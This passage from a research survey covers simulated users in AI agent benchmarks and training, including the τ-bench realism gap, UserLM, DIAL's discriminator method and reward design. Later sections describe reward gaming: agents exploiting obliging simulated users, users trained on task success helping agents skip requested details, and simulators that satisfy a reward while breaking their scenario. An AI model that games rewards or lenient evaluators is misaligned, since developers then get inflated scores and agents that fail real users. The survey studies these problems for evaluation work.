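Researchers also use simulated users to test finished agents, and there the same cooperativeness raises the scores. Zhou, Sun and colleagues measured this increase in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), using τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service for an airline and a shop. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer, the agent can look up and change records in a database, and a program checks at the end whether the database is in the right state. The researchers replaced the simulated customer with 451 people on 165 tasks. Each person received the customer's instructions, chatted with the same agent (which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2) and filled in a survey. Three separate groups each covered all the tasks, so the researchers could also measure how much people differ from one another.

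They then compared 31 language models in the customer's role with the human customers, using an index from 0 to 100. Four parts of the index cover behaviour: style of writing, how the customer gives out information, how the customer handles questions and uncertainty, and how the customer reacts to trouble. For each feature of behaviour, the score is

2 × smaller value ÷ (simulated value + human value) × 100

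For example, 49.0 per cent of the turns by a simulated customer running on GPT-4o contained a polite phrase, compared with 15.3 per cent of people's turns. The score is 2 × 15.3 ÷ (49.0 + 15.3) × 100 = 48. A fifth part compares the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers on easier and harder tasks, and the last compares how the simulated and human customers answered the survey.

The best simulated customer, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index. People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared one group of them with another. About two fifths of the gap comes from writing style, where DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 45.1 and people 87.4. Their scores for matching success rates were less than four points apart. So simulated customers are easy to tell from real ones, but a developer who cares mainly about success rates should look at that score separately, as Zhou and colleagues also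 recommend.

In one shop task, the customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name and postcode. A person typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", while the simulated customer gave the same details in a full sentence and added that it didn't remember the order number. The simulated customer finished in three turns and the person in eight. Only 1 per cent of GPT-4o's turns had three words or fewer, compared with 29 per cent of people's. When the agent opened the wrong booking in an airline task, the person repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else the agent could do.

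The agent completed 63.6 per cent of the tasks with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers. Most of the general-purpose models gave it a higher success rate than people did. An agent's score on such a benchmark is therefore likely to be too high, by as much as 14 points here. Simulated customers also hide differences between agents. If the customer volunteers every detail at the start, an agent that is good at drawing information out of terse customers gets no credit for that skill. Zhou and colleagues tested people with only one agent, so they could not check whether simulated customers would rank several agents correctly. They suggest comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check the ranking.

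The benchmark's check of success is another source of error. People judged 70.6 per cent of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be failures or only partly successful. When the researchers had GPT-5.1 fill in the survey instead of a person, it rated the agent much more human-like than people did, and it also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again. Replacing the program's check with a model's ratings would therefore introduce a different bias.

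The people in this study were also acting, since they were paid to work from a task sheet and didn't really have a broken air purifier. Most were English speakers in the United States. Customers with a real problem might be more impatient, which would widen the gap, or more careful with their order numbers, which would narrow it.

Changing the prompt didn't close the gap. On 50 of the tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. Its share of polite turns fell from 44 to 28 per cent, closer to people's 11 per cent on the same tasks. But its share of uncertain turns rose from 7 to 13 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for people, and its share of turns with long dashes rose from 59 to 73 per cent, compared with less than 2 per cent for people. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

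### Models trained to write like users

If instructing a model to play the user doesn't work, developers can train one to do it. Suh and colleagues took their training method from UserLM, which Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) describe in *Flipping the Dialogue*. Naous, Laban and colleagues swapped the roles in 343,951 WildChat conversations, so that the model reads the assistant's messages and learns to write the user's. The model also reads a summary of what the user wanted, which has to be vague because a simulated user that receives every detail simply repeats them.

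Naous and colleagues trained better simulated users when they started from a model that had only learned to continue text than from one already trained as an assistant. The better prompted assistants they tested were often worse at playing users. In one test, the simulated user asks a quiz question, and the assistant says that it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, avoided giving the answer only 39 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for UserLM, which has 8 billion parameters.

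The researchers then gave GPT-4o the assistant's role on 65 tasks in school maths and programming. It scored 74.6 per cent when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4 per cent when UserLM did. They regard the lower figure as more realistic, but no people did the tasks, so the true figure is unknown. UserLM conveyed only about 76 per cent of the information in the tasks, compared with about 85 per cent for GPT-4o, and in 44 per cent of its conversations it added requirements that were not in the task, such as a name for a function. The simulated user may therefore have caused some of the assistant's failures, as in the DuetSim example of the restaurant called the Ugly Duckling.

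On customer-service tasks, Zhou and colleagues also tested UserLM and three other models that specialise in imitating people. UserLM scored 62.0 on the realism index, below most of the general-purpose models, and sometimes opened by introducing itself as the customer service agent. The agent succeeded less often with each of the four specialised models than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attributed to the models' poor instruction-following rather than to their realism. So while assistants role-playing users make the task too easy, models that have learned to write like users can make it too hard.

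This is consistent with the Berkeley result, where training against the fine-tuned simulated user produced the best assistant. That simulated user had a short goal and an open-ended chat, like the people in its training data, while a customer in τ-bench has detailed instructions and a fixed identity. Suh and colleagues expected a model trained on WildChat to struggle in that role, and they recommend collecting conversations in each field where developers want to simulate users.

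Fine-tuning also teaches the model the most common messages at the expense of rare ones, a problem familiar to chatbot developers in 2015. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *DIAL*, saw this when they built simulated users for Ash, a mental health chatbot run by their company, Slingshot AI. They fine-tuned a model on up to 160,000 sessions with consenting users. In real users' sessions, 87 per cent of word pairs were distinct, compared with 78 per cent for simulated users after training on 40,000 sessions and 73 per cent after 160,000.

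Their remedy has two models compete. A discriminator reads a session message by message and estimates the probability p that the user is real. Each simulated message then earns

log(p after ÷ (1 − p after)) − log(p before ÷ (1 − p before))

If a message lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.5, its score is 0 − 1.39 = −1.39. For the two worst messages in a session, the simulated user writes eight alternatives. The researchers keep pairs in which one message raised the probability and the other lowered it, and train the simulated user to prefer the one that raised it. They then train a new discriminator on the improved simulated user and repeat the process.

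In 2017, Li and colleagues used a discriminator's score directly as a reward for a chatbot. Zhu and colleagues avoid continuous training against a fixed discriminator because the simulated user would eventually produce unrealistic messages that the discriminator rates as realistic. Their method trains the simulated user on a fixed set of pairs in each round, so it has less chance to learn such messages.

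After three rounds, 84 per cent of word pairs were distinct. Team members shown a real and a simulated session side by side picked the real one 55 per cent of the time, down from 67 per cent before the first round; guessing would give 50 per cent. The researchers also had 14 versions of the chatbot talk to the simulated users and counted how often each made mistakes from a fixed list. The correlation between these mistake rates and the same versions' rates with real users rose from 0.53 before the competition to 0.82 after two rounds, then fell to 0.78 after three. With 14 chatbots, a correlation of 0.82 is compatible with a true value between about 0.5 and 0.94, so the improvement is plausible but not certain. Nobody has yet trained a chatbot against these simulated users, so the result applies only to testing.

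### When the simulated user also has a reward

Zhu and colleagues warn against using task success as the reward when training a simulated user by reinforcement learning. They cite a simulator that Cheng and colleagues trained this way in 2022, and argue that the reward makes a simulated user more compliant, which defeats its purpose of exposing the agent's faults.

Suppose a simulated user wants a restaurant's phone number and address, and the agent gives only the number. If the user asks for the address, the conversation continues and may still fail. If the user says thank you and leaves, and the software counts a politely finished conversation as a success, both the user and the agent are rewarded. Training then makes the user complain less often, and the agent learns that it can leave out addresses. Checking the result against the user's goal prevents this exploit. But a simulated user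 could still raise the success rate by listing all its requirements in the first message, and an agent that practised with it would be unprepared for people who type only a few words at a time.

Zhu and colleagues ran into a mild form of the problem with MultiWOZ, a set of recorded booking dialogues. The software they used let the simulated user decide whether a conversation with a language-model agent was complete, and it didn't check the agent's answers. The success rate was 99.1 per cent when the user was a model that was only instructed to play the role, 98.3 per cent when the model was fine-tuned, and 93.0 per cent after three rounds of training against a discriminator. The researchers suggest that the lowest figure may be the most accurate, though they had no real users to compare it with.

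Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, treat the gap between simulated and real users mathematically. Let δᵢ be the difference between the two in how they respond at turn i, averaged over real conversations, and let R be the largest possible reward for one turn. For a conversation of H turns, they prove that an agent's total reward in simulation differs from its total reward with people by at most

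R × (H δ₀ + (H − 1) δ₁ + … + δ at the last turn)

An early difference counts more because it changes every later turn. If the difference is the same in every turn, the bound is R δ × H(H + 1) ÷ 2, which is 15 R δ for five turns and 55 R δ for ten, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the possible error. This is a worst case that assumes a reward at every turn. In the paper's experiments the reward comes only at the end, and the same argument gives a bound of R times the sum of the differences, which grows only in proportion to the length.

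Their remedy is to fine-tune the simulated user before the assistant trains with it. They tested this on a small assistant with 4 billion parameters. In one task, the assistant helped a user edit a document, and the reward was the BLEU overlap between the final text and a hidden target text. In the other, it worked through a maths problem with a student, and the reward was 1 for a correct final answer.

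| Assistant | Document editing (BLEU) | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| Trained on recorded conversations | 33.8 | 85.0% |
| Trained with a prompted simulated user | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| Trained with a fine-tuned simulated user | 34.6 | 91.5% |

In document editing, the assistant did worse after practising with the prompted simulated user than with no practice. Wang and colleagues report that prompted users tended to accept wrong answers and reveal the hidden solution too early, and that agents learn to exploit this. Practising with the fine-tuned user avoided this drop, but its lead over recorded conversations in document editing was smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The same was true of its lead over the prompted user in maths.

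The comparison is also weaker evidence about people than it seems, because no real users took part at any stage. The "human" messages that the fine-tuned user learned to imitate came from Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model instructed to play a user. The same model played the user in the final test. The experiment therefore shows that an assistant does better with one simulated user after practising with a smaller model trained to imitate it, which fits the cross-simulator results from Berkeley.

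Other recent work looks for a reward that makes simulated users realistic without making them obliging. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) objects to training a simulated user to reproduce a real user's exact message, since the user could have typed many others. Its reward comes from a judge model that reads the user's earlier messages and scores how hard it is to tell the simulated message from the real one. In contrast, *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes language models as "ill-suited" to recognising natural messages and uses a trained discriminator for that part of the reward.

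The same work adds a reward for coverage, the share of the task's sub-goals that the simulated user mentions. A simulated user with the full task description can get the full reward by paraphrasing it, much as the chatbot in *DialoGPT* got its reward by repeating the user's message. The researchers therefore give the simulated user a vaguer description and show the full one only to the judge. Another reward encourages the simulated user to leave the conversation when every sub-goal is met, and not before.

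*MIMESIS* (2026) describes a simulated user for agents to practise with, which is trained to show assigned behaviours at the right moment in a conversation. An evaluator scores whether the behaviour appears, whether its timing fits, and whether the messages sound natural and stay consistent with the task. The simulated user sometimes described its assigned behaviour instead of acting it out, as if an impatient customer announced that he was impatient, so the developers added a rule that halves the reward when this happens. Consistency is only one part of the total score, so a simulated user can still earn a high reward while breaking one of the conditions of its scenario.
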